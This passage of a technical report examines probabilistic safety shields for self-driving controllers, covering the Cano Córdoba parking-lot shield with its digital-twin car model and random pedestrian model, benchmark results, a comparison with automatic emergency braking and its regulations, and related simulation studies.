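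Cano Córdoba proves that a least intrusive correct shield does exist for the avoidance ratio. The two theorems are compatible because "correct" in the thesis means that each command passes the ratio test, which does not limit the total risk.

Another way to avoid the problem is to give the shield more information. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *ProSh* (2025) both add a record of risk to the state, so that the controller can plan with its remaining allowance. At the fork, such a controller would have to declare in advance how much of the allowance belongs to each street. This is difficult when what happens next is random. The theoretical results of *ProSh* cover only deterministic environments, and it leaves the division of risk among random outcomes to future work. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a shield that allows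 every safe policy and no unsafe one, even when the probabilities are uncertain. That seems to contradict Heck and colleagues, but both results could hold if the controller in *Robust Shielding* also supplies information that Heck and colleagues exclude from their definition of a shield.

### Assuming the best or the worst

Since a shield observes only one course of events, it has to assume something about the others. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic* shield, which assumes that the controller would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the controller has taken:

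extra risk = the sum over all steps of (probability of getting this far) × (risk of the chosen action − lowest risk in that state)

When the next action would push this total above the allowance, the shield permits only the safest actions. In the four-decision example, the first B adds 10% and uses up the allowance. A second B would add another 9% (0.9 × 10%), so the shield blocks it, and the total risk stays at 10%.

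The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the controller would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else, so it permits a risky action only after the controller has taken enough safe ones. In the four-decision example, it blocks B until the controller has taken A three times and then allows B at the last step.

At the fork, the optimistic shield allows the dangerous command on each street because the command contributes 50% to the total risk there. The total can therefore reach 100%. The pessimistic shield blocks the command on both streets, so the total is 0%. In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a safe policy but may let an unsafe one through, while the pessimistic shield always keeps the total within the limit but may block safe policies.

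A *saturated* shield lies between these extremes. It guarantees the total limit, and permitting any further policy would break that guarantee. At the fork, one saturated shield permits the dangerous command only on the left and another permits it only on the right. Neither is better in general, so somebody has to choose between them.

Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no direct way to compute one, so they approach one gradually. They start with a shield that permits only the safest actions, then go through a log of actions the controller has tried to take. For each one, they calculate the highest total risk that any controller could reach if the shield also permitted that action, and they permit it if the result is within the limit. The order of the log matters because an unimportant action early on can use up risk that could have allowed a more useful one later.

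The same procedure can run while the system is operating. The shield blocks a new risky action the first time it comes up and, if the calculation permits, allows it from the next journey onwards. The update has to wait until the journey is over. At the fork, a shield that updated immediately would allow the dangerous command on whichever street the car was on, and the total risk would again be 100%.

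### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested these shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a power-management problem and two drone-delivery maps. They used three kinds of controller: one that optimized only for reward, one trained to be cautious, and one that acted at random. The table shows results for the reward-only controller with a total risk limit of 20%. Each cell gives the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the controller's choices that the shield allowed.

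| Shield | Power management | Small drone map | Large drone map |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all | 91.2%, all |
| Worst-case | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Collision ratio | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
| Additive | 47.9%, about 100% | 24.0%, about 100% | 13.9%, 92% |
| Optimistic | 16.5%, about 100% | 24.2%, about 100% | 58.6%, 97% |
| Pessimistic | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% | 0%, 16% |
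| Built from a log | 9.7%, 91% | 20.0%, 66% | 20.0%, 74% |
| Built during operation | 6.2%, 87% | 16.0%, 54% | 19.7%, 73% |

In every benchmark, some policy could avoid all risk, so the collision ratio gives the same results as the worst-case shield. The additive shield limits how much riskier an action can be than the safest one, measured as a difference instead of a ratio. It tended to be either too permissive or too strict. In the first two problems in the table, it never restricted the controller, and in the corridor, with a limit of 10%, it was as strict as the worst-case shield.

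On the large drone map, however, the additive shield allowed more choices than either of the gradually built shields and had a lower risk. A rule without a guarantee can work well if its setting happens to suit the problem, but a guarantee protects an engineer who doesn't know whether the setting is suitable.

The gradually built shields stayed within the limit in every case in the table and allowed much more than the worst-case shield, especially on the drone maps. Building a shield during operation had little disadvantage compared with building it from a log of a million steps. Memory of past choices was often necessary. On the large drone map, a version that used only the current state was as strict as the worst-case shield, although in the power-management problem it allowed slightly more than the version with memory.

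Computing speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for a car that decides every half second, because even the slowest shield in the main comparison processed about 700 queries per second on a single processor core. Journey length may be a problem. Those tests used journeys of 50 steps, which would be 25 seconds of driving, and the shield built during operation became slower as journeys grew longer. That shield also can't permit a risky action after a particular history until it has encountered that history, and a car in traffic would seldom repeat the same 50 steps.

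None of the benchmarks includes a car or a pedestrian, and the guarantees assume that the shield has the complete MDP. A shield for a car near people usually has only a smaller model of the safety-relevant part, a case that Heck and colleagues leave to future work.

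## How was a working model of a car and its pedestrians built?

The parking-lot shield also relies on a partial model, which Cano Córdoba built from measurements of a simulated car and assumptions about how people walk. Cano Córdoba describes the shield as the first probabilistic one in a realistic driving simulation.

The work was part of FOCETA, an EU-funded project on autonomous systems with learned components. One of its two test cases was automated valet parking, in which the driver leaves the car at a drop-off zone and the car drives itself to a free space. *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components* (Esen and Liao, 2023) describes the car's software. A planner chooses a path, a neural network finds people and objects in the camera images, and a learned controller follows the path. The car may drive at up to 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h,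 and its acceleration must stay between −7 and 2 m/s². The main safety goal is that the car never hits a pedestrian while moving. A later study of the same system, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), uses the same safety goal.

The shield can replace the learned controller's throttle and brake commands but not its steering commands, so it can stop the car for a pedestrian but can't steer around one.

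### From a sensor reading to a model state

The simulator logs every position on a fixed map of the parking lot, but what matters for safety is where a person is relative to the car. The shield therefore uses coordinates that travel with the car. The car is always at the origin, and the x-axis points in its direction of travel. Let θ be the angle between this direction and the map's x-axis. If the car is at map position (c_x, c_y) and a person is at (p_x, p_y), the person's position as seen from the car is:

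x = (p_x − c_x) cos θ + (p_y − c_y) sin θ

y = −(p_x − c_x) sin θ + (p_y − c_y) cos θ

Suppose the car is at (10, 20), moving 2 m/s east and 1.5 m/s north. Its speed is 2.5 m/s, cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6. A person at (16, 26) is then 8.4 m ahead of the car and 1.2 m to its left.

The model can contain only a finite number of states, so the shield rounds these values to a grid. It multiplies each one by a constant μ and takes the nearest whole number:

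X = round(μ × x)

After trial and error, Cano Córdoba chose μ = 1/2 for both distances and speeds. According to the formula, one grid unit stands for 2 m or 2 m/s. The person in the example is at grid position (4, 1), which stands for 8 m ahead and 2 m to the left. The car's speed becomes 1 unit, or 2 m/s.

The thesis is inconsistent about this multiplier. Larger values give a coarser grid according to a nearby sentence, but a finer one in the formula. If the multiplier were the cell size, 1/2 would mean cells of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s. Cells of 2 m are more likely, because the thesis gives the grid units as 1/μ and its later equations use the multiplier the same way.

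The 2 m grid is very coarse for a parking lot. The model rounds every speed between 1 and 3 m/s to 2 m/s, so a car that keeps to the project's limit of 2.8 m/s has only two forward speeds, 0 and 2 m/s.

A complete state has four grid values: the car's position along its direction of travel, the car's speed, and the pedestrian's x and y coordinates. The origin is fixed where the car was when the controller proposed the command, so the state must include the car's position as the model follows it forward for several steps. The model assumes that the car keeps going straight during that time.

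Cano Córdoba does not give the size of the modelled area. If the model covered 20 m ahead, 10 m to either side and speeds up to 10 m/s, a grid with 2 m cells would have 11 × 6 × 11 × 11 = 7,986 states. With cells of 0.5 m and 0.5 m/s, it would have about 1.4 million. The number of states matters because TEMPEST, the program that computed the shield, stores each one individually. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, say this restricts the program to small models.

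### Sampling a simulated car

The crosswalk model calculates the car's motion with two lines of arithmetic. For the parking lot, Cano Córdoba used a *digital twin*, a detailed simulation of one particular machine, in this case the Simrod, a car that Siemens uses for engineering tests. Engineers can check the accuracy of their simulations against the physical Simrod, as Debille (2019) explains in *Good digital twins don't lie*.

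FOCETA's researchers could use the digital twin only as a black box, without seeing its equations. They could set a starting speed and a pedal command, run the simulation for one time step, and read the new position and speed. The twin simulates only a car on an empty road, so any interaction with pedestrians had to come from another part of the model.

Running the twin for every possible speed and pedal position would have taken too long, so Cano Córdoba sampled eleven reference speeds, from 0 to 10 m/s in steps of 1 m/s, and seven pedal commands. On a scale from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle), the commands are −0.75, −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the hardest braking command in the model is three quarters of full braking.

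Each of the 77 combinations represents a small range of real values. A pedal command of −0.5 at 4 m/s, for example, represents commands between −0.625 and −0.375 at speeds between 3.5 and 4.5 m/s. Cano Córdoba drew 100 random pairs from each range and ran the twin once for each pair, for 7,700 runs in total. An outcome that occurs less than once in 100 runs may therefore be missing from the model.

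Two assumptions turn these runs into a model:

1. The change in speed depends mainly on the pedal command and the current speed. The car's position and its previous acceleration don't matter.
2. The distance covered in one step is proportional to the starting speed, and the ratio between them depends mainly on the pedal command.

The model sets the probability of each change in speed to the share of runs in which it occurred. Suppose that in 100 runs at 4 m/s with the brake at −0.5, the car loses between 1 and 3 m/s in 70 runs and less than 1 m/s in the other 30. The model records speed in steps of 2 m/s, so it rounds a loss of between 1 and 3 m/s to 2 m/s and a smaller loss to zero. The modelled car therefore has a 70% chance of slowing to 2 m/s and a 30% chance of staying at 4 m/s.

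Rounding can cancel small changes. If the car loses less than 1 m/s in all 100 runs, the modelled car never slows down, however long it brakes. With a braking deceleration of 2 m/s², this would happen whenever the time step is shorter than half a second.

The distance has no randomness. For each combination of pedal command and reference speed, Cano Córdoba looks for the ratio γ that best predicts the distance Δx from the starting speed u. The best ratio is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, (Δx − γu)², over the 100 runs. Setting the derivative of this sum to zero gives:

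γ = (sum of u × Δx) / (sum of u²)

Suppose three runs start at 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4 m/s, and the car brakes at 2 m/s² for half a second. It covers 1.55, 1.75 and 1.95 m. Multiplying each starting speed by its distance and adding the results gives 21.16. Dividing that by the sum of the squared speeds, 48.32, gives a ratio of about 0.44 seconds. For a car at 4 m/s, the predicted distance is 1.75 m, which rounds to one 2 m cell, so the modelled car moves 2 m.

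The second assumption isn't exactly true, even for this idealised car. Under constant braking, the distance is the starting speed times the duration, minus an amount that doesn't depend on the speed. Fitting a separate ratio for each reference speed removes most of the error. This doesn't correct the error for a car that starts from rest, because any ratio times zero is zero, so the modelled car gains speed in the first step but does not move until the second. A real car accelerating at 2 m/s² would cover 0.25 m in half a second, which is small compared with a 2 m cell.

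Rounding the distance can cause a larger error. A car coasting at 2 m/s covers 0.8 m in 0.4 seconds, which is less than half a cell and rounds to zero. The model rounds again at every step, so this car would never move in the model, even with a longer lookahead.

The actual model may have this problem, depending on the length of its time step, which Cano Córdoba does not report. With 2 m cells, a car coasting at 2 m/s moves only if the step is at least about half a second, and it moves at the correct speed only if the step is one second. With 0.5 m cells, a step of an eighth of a second would be enough for the car to move.

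### Checking the two assumptions

Cano Córdoba tested the assumptions by looking for correlations in the samples. The pedal command correlated very strongly with the change in speed, and the starting speed correlated very strongly with the distance. In a few samples, the car lost less speed than expected for the brake command because it had started so slowly that it stopped before the end of the step.

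The high correlations are weak evidence for the two assumptions, although the thesis treats them as validating both. Over a short step, the distance is roughly the speed multiplied by the duration, so the correlation would be high for almost any car. The samples also can't be used to tell whether previous acceleration matters, because each run lasts a single step with one constant pedal command, and no car starts the step already braking or accelerating. In a real car, brake pressure takes time to build up, so a car that is already braking may slow more in the next step than one that has just started braking.

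A more direct test would give the digital twin and the model the same sequence of pedal commands and compare the results after several steps, because the shield depends on predictions that far ahead. The thesis does not report such a test.

### Pedestrians as random movement

The pedestrian model, which has no equivalent of the digital twin, draws a person's velocities along the x-axis and the y-axis independently at each step from a normal distribution with a mean of zero. The standard deviation σ is 2 m/s for adults, 1 m/s for elderly people and 3 m/s for children. All directions are equally likely.

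The thesis gives the pedestrian's average speed as √2 × σ, but this is the root-mean-square speed. The average of the squared speed is σ² + σ² = 2σ², and its square root is √2 × σ. The ordinary average speed is σ × √(π/2), or about 1.25σ, which is 11% lower.

| Pedestrian | σ on each axis | Root-mean-square speed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elderly person | 1 m/s | 1.41 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
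| Adult | 2 m/s | 2.83 m/s | 2.51 m/s |
| Child | 3 m/s | 4.24 m/s | 3.76 m/s |

The model needs probabilities for moving from one grid cell to another. If a step lasts half a second, an adult's movement along one axis has a standard deviation of 1 m. There is a 68% chance that the adult moves less than 1 m along that axis, which rounds to no movement when cells are 2 m wide. The chance of moving one cell is 16% in each direction, and the chance of moving two or more cells is about 0.3% in total.

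Each draw is independent of the last, so the modelled pedestrian has no heading and can reverse direction at every step. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that giving pedestrians some inertia would be more realistic, but considers the problem less serious because they move slowly.

### From two models to a lookup table

The full model combines the car and the pedestrian into one Markov decision process. It assumes that they move independently, so the probability of a joint outcome is the product of two probabilities:

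P(new car state and new pedestrian state) = P(new car state) × P(new pedestrian state)

The pedal command affects only the car's probabilities. In the examples above, the braking car has a 70% chance of slowing from 4 to 2 m/s. An adult ahead has a 16% chance of moving one cell towards the car and a 68% chance of not moving sideways, so the chance of the adult moving one cell straight towards the car is about 11%. The chance that the car slows down and the adult makes this move in the same step is about 7.5%.

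Independence keeps the calculation simple, but it means that the modelled person never stops or steps back because a car is coming.

The safety rule is the avoidance ratio. Cano Córdoba doesn't specify its factor, the horizon, or which grid cells count as a collision, so other researchers could follow the method but couldn't reproduce the same shield from the thesis.

TEMPEST then calculates the shield. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the EU's public summary of FOCETA's work up to October 2023, lists TEMPEST among the project's tools. Pranger, Könighofer and colleagues (2021) describe it in *TEMPEST* as an extension of Storm, an established program for calculating probabilities in such models. The user writes the model in a specialised language and adds a one-line specification. One of their examples specifies a post-shield with an avoidance ratio of 0.95 that checks for crashes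 up to 14 steps ahead.

The result is a lookup table. For every state and command, a post-shield's table lists the command that the car should execute. For instance, Pranger and colleagues show a table for a warehouse robot with a state in which the shield keeps "west" but replaces "east" with "west". Their warehouse models had between 5,184 and 186,624 states.

The shield calculates very little while the car drives. It takes the person's position relative to the car, rounds that position and the car's speed to the grid, rounds the proposed pedal command to one of the representative values, and reads the matching table entry. Each type of pedestrian has its own table, so the perception system must also recognise whether the person is an adult, an elderly person or a child.

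Pranger and Könighofer write that users used to have to extract such a table from TEMPEST's output by hand and write their own code to connect it to the learning software. Their Python library, TempestPy, released a year after the thesis, does most of this automatically. The engineer still has to supply the model of the environment and the function that converts observations into model states, which were the main work in the parking lot.

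Other tools may need less rounding by hand. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a program that handles continuously changing quantities, such as speed, and stores its shields as compact decision trees. Its models can call external C libraries, so an engineer might be able to call a car simulation directly from the model, though this could be impractical if the simulation is as slow as the Simrod's digital twin.

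### Several pedestrians at once

The model contains only one pedestrian. Adding more would quickly make it too large. With the 2 m grid and the modelled area assumed earlier, one pedestrian gives 7,986 states, two give about 966,000 and three give about 117 million.

Cano Córdoba instead uses a separate shield for each pedestrian near the car. Each shield works out which pedal commands are safe for its own pedestrian, and the car may use only the commands that all the shields allow. This keeps the tables small, and the same table works for any number of adults, but it also means the model leaves out how pedestrians affect one another.

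The combined shield also needs its own way of choosing a replacement for a blocked command. Suppose the controller proposes accelerating and two shields both block it. One might replace it with coasting, while the other forbids coasting and replaces it with braking, so braking is the only command both allow. The thesis requires the replacement to respect all the shields but doesn't specify how to choose when several commands would do.

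Sometimes no command is acceptable to every shield. Suppose an adult is standing ahead of the car and a child is right beside it. Braking is the best way to avoid the adult, but it keeps the car next to the child for longer. Accelerating takes the car past the child but towards the adult. The probabilities of avoiding a collision might be as follows, with three commands instead of seven to keep the example short:

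| Command | Avoiding the adult | Avoiding the child |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 80% |
| Coast | 85% | 88% |
| Accelerate | 60% | 98% |

With a factor of 0.9, the adult's shield requires at least 0.9 × 99%, or 89.1%, and allows only braking. The child's shield requires at least 0.9 × 98%, or 88.2%, and allows only accelerating. No command satisfies both shields, and Cano Córdoba acknowledges that the shield's behaviour is undefined in this case.

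A model with both pedestrians would not have this problem, because the avoidance ratio always allows the safest command available. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a rough estimate of the car's chance of avoiding both people, which is about 79% if it brakes, 75% if it coasts and 59% if it accelerates. The limit would be 0.9 × 79%, or about 71%, so the larger model would allow both braking and coasting. The estimate is rough because each shield assumes that the car will later do whatever is best for its own pedestrian, and the car can't always do this for both.

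Separate shields can also be too permissive. Suppose five people are near the car, and for each of them some command would certainly avoid a collision. With a factor of 0.9, each shield allows a command with a 10% chance of hitting its pedestrian. If a command carries this risk for all five, every shield allows it, although the chance of hitting at least one person is about 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

When the lists have no command in common, a simple fallback would be to choose the command with the lowest combined risk. TempestPy already has a similar fallback for a single shield with an absolute limit. To use it with several pedestrians, the shields would have to keep the probabilities behind their decisions, because a table of only replacement commands doesn't show which of two forbidden commands is riskier.

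Cano Córdoba never encountered an empty list in the experiments, and explains that at low speeds, full braking is usually safe wherever the pedestrians are. The project's limits support this, because a car that brakes at 7 m/s² from 2.8 m/s stops in 0.4 seconds and 0.56 m, so it is unlikely to reach anyone ahead. The child beside the car is a danger only if touching a stationary or nearly stationary car counts as a collision, and FOCETA's safety goal does not count contact with a stationary one. At 10 m/s, the highest speed in the samples, the same brakes would take about 7 m to stop the car, and conflicts between shields would be more likely.

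## Does a shield do better than automatic emergency braking?

If full braking is nearly always safe at parking-lot speeds, automatic emergency braking (AEB) might protect pedestrians as well as a shield does. AEB is much simpler and brakes hard only when a collision is imminent. Cano Córdoba compared the parking-lot shield with AEB.

### One prediction or many

AEB usually brakes the car when the *time to collision* falls below a threshold. The time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is moving at 10 m/s and a person is standing 15 m ahead, the time to collision is 1.5 seconds. If the person is walking towards the car at 1 m/s, it is about 1.4 seconds.

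The right time-to-collision threshold for braking depends on speed. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs a time to collision of at least 0.2 seconds to stop from 2.8 m/s, 0.7 seconds from 10 m/s and 1.4 seconds from 20 m/s. A fixed threshold of one second would therefore trigger braking earlier than necessary in a parking lot and too late on a fast road.

The calculation considers only one future, in which the car and the person both keep their current speeds. It also measures distance only along the car's direction of travel, so the system needs a separate estimate of whether the person will be in the car's path. That estimate is harder to make when the car is turning. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026), which simulates conflicts at intersections in CARLA, uses a version of time to collision for curved paths because it is more accurate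 there.

A probabilistic shield considers many possible futures. Suppose an adult is standing just outside the car's path. The car and the adult won't collide at their current speeds, so AEB does nothing. In the parking-lot model, however, the adult may move towards the path in the next step. The shield includes this possibility in its risk calculation and may replace accelerating with coasting or light braking while the adult is still standing there.

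AEB does have one advantage, however, because it uses the person's measured speed, while the parking-lot shield stores only the person's position. The shield therefore calculates the same risk for an adult standing beside the path as for one running towards it from the same spot.

### What the rules require of AEB

The US standard for AEB, FMVSS 127, dates from May 2024. It requires cars to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness and to brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h), according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026). An amendment in the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) corrected an error in the test where an obstacle hides the pedestrian, but kept the requirement for all new light vehicles.

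Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the US mandate for automatic emergency braking (AEB). NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, has proposed moving this deadline to September 2031. Its press release of 24 November 2026 is titled *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, but the extension is not yet final, and the public has 60 days to comment. NHTSA reports that almost all new light vehicles already have some form of AEB, but that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

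UN Regulation 152, which many other countries use, is less demanding. It sets requirements for cars that have AEB, but each country decides whether to make AEB compulsory. The regulation's text is the appendix to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft that would make AEB compulsory for new models from November 2027.

Under the regulation, pedestrian AEB must work at least between 20 and 60 km/h and must command a deceleration of at least 5 m/s². A passenger car must avoid the pedestrian entirely at speeds up to 40 km/h. From 60 km/h, it may hit the person at up to 35 km/h. These limits apply in daylight on a dry, flat road, when the car is driving straight and one clearly visible person crosses at a right angle at no more than 5 km/h. Outside these conditions, the system must not switch itself off, but the regulation sets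 no maximum impact speed.

A UN working group is now reviewing these limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Terms of reference for a new AEBS informal working group* (April 2026) instructs the group to draft requirements for pedestrians at night and look into higher avoidance speeds and false activations.

The self-parking car drives at no more than 10 km/h, and the UN requirement only begins at 20 km/h, so a system could meet the regulation without ever braking for anyone in a parking lot. The AEB in the Prescan test was therefore the project's own baseline, and its results are weak evidence of how well AEB works in cars on sale.

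### Twenty scenes in a parking lot

Cano Córdoba tested 20 configurations of one parking-lot scene, with a fixed start and goal and random starting positions and velocities for the pedestrians. Each configuration ran for 20 seconds with only AEB, with only the shield, and with both. When both triggered, AEB took priority. The table gives averages and standard deviations, which measure how much the results varied.

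| | AEB only | Shield only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 4.07 ± 0.96 | 3.95 ± 0.86 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.0 ± 2.0 | 4.4 ± 1.6 |
| Time with AEB active (%) | 19 ± 11 | n/a | 8 ± 8 |
| Brake use (0 to 1) | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.29 ± 0.27 | 0.49 ± 0.26 |
| Throttle use (0 to 1) | 0.51 ± 0.21 | 0.40 ± 0.18 | 0.46 ± 0.24 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.36 ± 0.20 | 0.44 ± 0.18 |
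| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.65 ± 0.65 | 0.93 ± 0.86 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 12.8 ± 5.2 | 14.2 ± 4.4 |

*Jerk*, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt, was 35% lower with the shield alone than with AEB alone. With the shield, the car also used both pedals less and stayed about as close to its goal. In one run that Cano Córdoba shows in detail, the shield braked earlier and more gently than AEB.

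### Smoother, but is it safer?

The shield's advantage in comfort is plausible but not certain. With 20 runs per arrangement and spreads this large, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.23 m/s³ in average jerk, if the runs were independent. The measured difference, 0.35 m/s³, is only about one and a half times that. The evidence is somewhat stronger for acceleration, where the difference is twice what chance would typically produce.

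Much of the spread probably comes from differences between configurations, since some random placements of pedestrians require more braking than others. All three arrangements used the same configurations, so comparing their results on each one would remove this source of variation and might show a clearer advantage. The thesis reports only the overall averages.

The clearest difference is that adding the shield reduced AEB's active time from 19% to 8%, or from 3.8 to 1.6 seconds per run. That change is too large to attribute to chance, and it suggests that the shield often dealt with problems before they became emergencies.

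But the car used the brake more with both systems than with either one alone, and it stayed further from its goal. Cano Córdoba suggests that the combination may be overly conservative. Part of the extra brake use may also come from the car standing still, since it was probably stationary with the brake pressed for a good part of each run. Full braking can slow this car by about 7 m/s², yet its average acceleration, counting braking as positive, was below 0.5 m/s² in all three arrangements.

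Combining the shield with AEB also lost most of the gain in comfort, with a jerk of 0.93 m/s³ against 1.00 for AEB alone. This matters because a car sold where AEB is compulsory would need both systems, unless the shield could pass the AEB tests by itself. The rule that gives AEB priority may partly explain the loss, since it replaces the shield's gentle braking command with a hard one whenever both intervene. Letting AEB act only when the shield's braking is too weak might keep more of the benefit, but Cano Córdoba did not test this.

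The results don't favour either system on safety. The average distance to the pedestrian differs by 13 cm between the shield and AEB, far less than the variation between runs. An average over 20 seconds can also hide a dangerously close approach, since a car could average 4 m from the nearest person and still touch someone.

Cano Córdoba leaves out collision counts because the scenes were designed to end in a collision unless a safety system intervened. That justifies omitting the count for an unprotected car, but the counts for each safety system would still be useful. Even zero collisions in 20 runs would be weak evidence, because a system that fails in 14% of such scenes would have about a 5% chance of avoiding a collision in all 20.

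The AEB baseline is another limitation. Cano Córdoba does not report its time-to-collision threshold, and any system that waits until the last moment will brake harshly. A simple rule that brakes lightly at three seconds to collision and fully at one second might be as smooth as the shield, without a Markov decision process or a digital twin. The test can't show whether the shield's advantage comes from calculating probabilities or from braking earlier.

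The same project created both the shield and the simulated pedestrians. The pedestrians' starting positions and velocities were sampled randomly rather than taken from recordings of people in parking lots, and the thesis does not describe them reacting to the car. Real people sometimes stop to let a car pass, or walk out because they expect it to stop, and either behavior could change which system does better.

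### Newer tests in simulation

More recent work supports looking further ahead, though not with realistic cars. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) takes a type of shield that rates only the next action and extends it to *options*, which are sequences of actions such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". An option's safety is the probability that every step in it will be safe.

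Calculating this probability directly would require a model of how the surroundings change. Ascari and colleagues instead train a program called a *safety critic* to estimate the probability from experience. After each step, the critic adjusts its estimate using the safety of that step and its estimate for the rest of the option.

The shield then multiplies the controller's probability of choosing each option by the option's estimated safety. Suppose the controller would go straight 80% of the time and turn left 20% of the time, and the estimated safety is 10% for going straight and 100% for turning left. The products are 0.08 and 0.20, so after rescaling, the car goes straight 29% of the time and turns left 71% of the time. The shield makes dangerous options rarer but blocks them only if their estimated safety is zero.

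The tests used LogiCity, a simulated city made of grid squares. During school time, pedestrians occupy squares on the shortest route to the goal, and the car has to go around them. On one map, the car has a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous action instead of the one it chose, a crude form of inertia. A one-step shield, which checks only the neighbouring square, may therefore trigger a stop too late. On this map, option shielding led to 98% fewer safety violations than the one-step shield when the critic was trained beforehand, and 75% fewer when the critic was trained alongside the controller.

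On a larger map, the car with the one-step shield also had few violations, but unlike the car with option shielding, it never learned to reach the goal.

These are large improvements, but the experiments assume perfect sensors and correct safety rules, and the car moves one square at a time. Ascari and colleagues ran no tests in CARLA, which they describe as a natural next step.

*GuardAD* (2026) adds a safety layer to DriveLM, a language model that makes driving decisions from camera images. In a test in the CARLA simulator, a pedestrian suddenly rushes into the car's lane. The collision rate was 65% for DriveLM alone and 40% with the safety layer. An experienced human driver collided in 35% of 20 trials.

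The human drove the simulated car, but the two automated versions only judged recorded observations. A trial counted as a collision unless the system ordered a stop in the last 2.5 seconds before impact. An order given 0.2 seconds before impact would therefore count as a success, even though a car at 10 m/s would be only 2 m from the person. The improvement from 65% to 40% is a difference of five trials out of 20, which could be chance. Neither this test nor the LogiCity experiments included AEB for comparison.

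CARLA can provide harder scenes than the 20 in the parking lot. In *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* (2025), pedestrians come out at random times. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tests a learned emergency-braking system among as many as 50 pedestrians, 40% of them running and 40% crossing unexpectedly. The runners move at 6 km/h, about 1.7 m/s, so even the crosswalk shield's 2 m/s limit would cover them. Researchers could test the safety question that the Prescan averages leave open by running the same scenes with AEB, with a shield and with both, and recording every collision and its impact speed.

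## Which facts about the street are left out, and what does that cost?

AEB uses a pedestrian's measured speed, while the parking-lot shield uses only the person's position. Walking speed is one of many facts a shield's model can leave out. Two other published models of a car and a pedestrian help show the range of choices, although neither was built for shields.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a car that hit someone at a crosswalk drove as if a collision had been its goal. Its model, the crosswalk MDP in the table below, includes a slippery stretch of road and a parked truck. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) surveys mathematical methods for proving that machines meet their requirements. In one of its case studies, a car plans a route through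 a small grid of streets with traffic lights while a pedestrian moves at random.

| | Crosswalk game | Parking-lot MDP | Crosswalk MDP | Gridworld car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car speed | 0 to 20 m/s | Yes | 0 to 5 m/s | No |
| Steering | No | No | No | Turns at intersections |
| Pedestrian position | Distance from the crosswalk | Ahead of and beside the car | Along and across the road | Which intersection |
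| Pedestrian velocity | No | No | No | No |
| Road friction | No | No | Slippery stretch | No |
| Blocked view | No | No | Parked truck | Only for traffic lights |
| Traffic light | No | No | No | Yes |
| Reaction to the car | No | No | Hesitancy factor | No |

All four models store the pedestrian's position but not their walking speed or direction. In the crosswalk game, the only effect of this omission is that the car brakes early, because the game allows for every movement up to 2 m/s. An MDP instead has to assign each movement a probability, which can be far too high or too low without the person's velocity.

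### Walking without a direction

The parking-lot model draws a new random velocity for the pedestrian at every step. Suppose an adult walks steadily towards the car's path at 1.4 m/s, covering 5.6 m in four seconds. The thesis doesn't give the probability of this walk in the model, so it is calculated below, assuming steps of half a second.

The modelled adult's movement along one axis has a standard deviation of 1 m per step. Steps in opposite directions partly cancel, so the standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of steps. After eight steps it is √8 × 1 m, or 2.83 m. The steady walker's 5.6 m is 1.98 standard deviations, so the modelled adult gets that far in a given direction only about 2% of the time. For an elderly person who walks steadily at 1 m/s, the corresponding probability is about 0.2%.

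| Time | Adult at 1.4 m/s | Chance of getting that far in the model | Elderly person at 1 m/s | Chance of getting that far in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.7 m | 24% | 0.5 m | 16% |
| 1 s | 1.4 m | 16% | 1 m | 8% |
| 2 s | 2.8 m | 8% | 2 m | 2% |
| 4 s | 5.6 m | 2% | 4 m | 0.2% |

Rounding positions to a 2 m grid would raise the four-second figures to about 6% and 1%, still very low for someone walking to their car.

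Within a single second, the model has the opposite fault and lets people change speed and direction too abruptly. In about a third of all steps, the modelled adult moves faster than 3 m/s, a moderate running pace, even after standing still, and may reverse direction in the next step. In the experiment reported in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, people took about 2 m to reach their full walking speed, whatever the car was doing. A person who accelerates evenly to 1.4 m/s over that distance covers only about 6 cm in the first half second. The shield is therefore too cautious about people standing still and not cautious enough about people crossing with a purpose.

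Cano Córdoba considers the missing inertia less serious because pedestrians move slowly. But what matters is how fast people walk compared with the random movement in the model:

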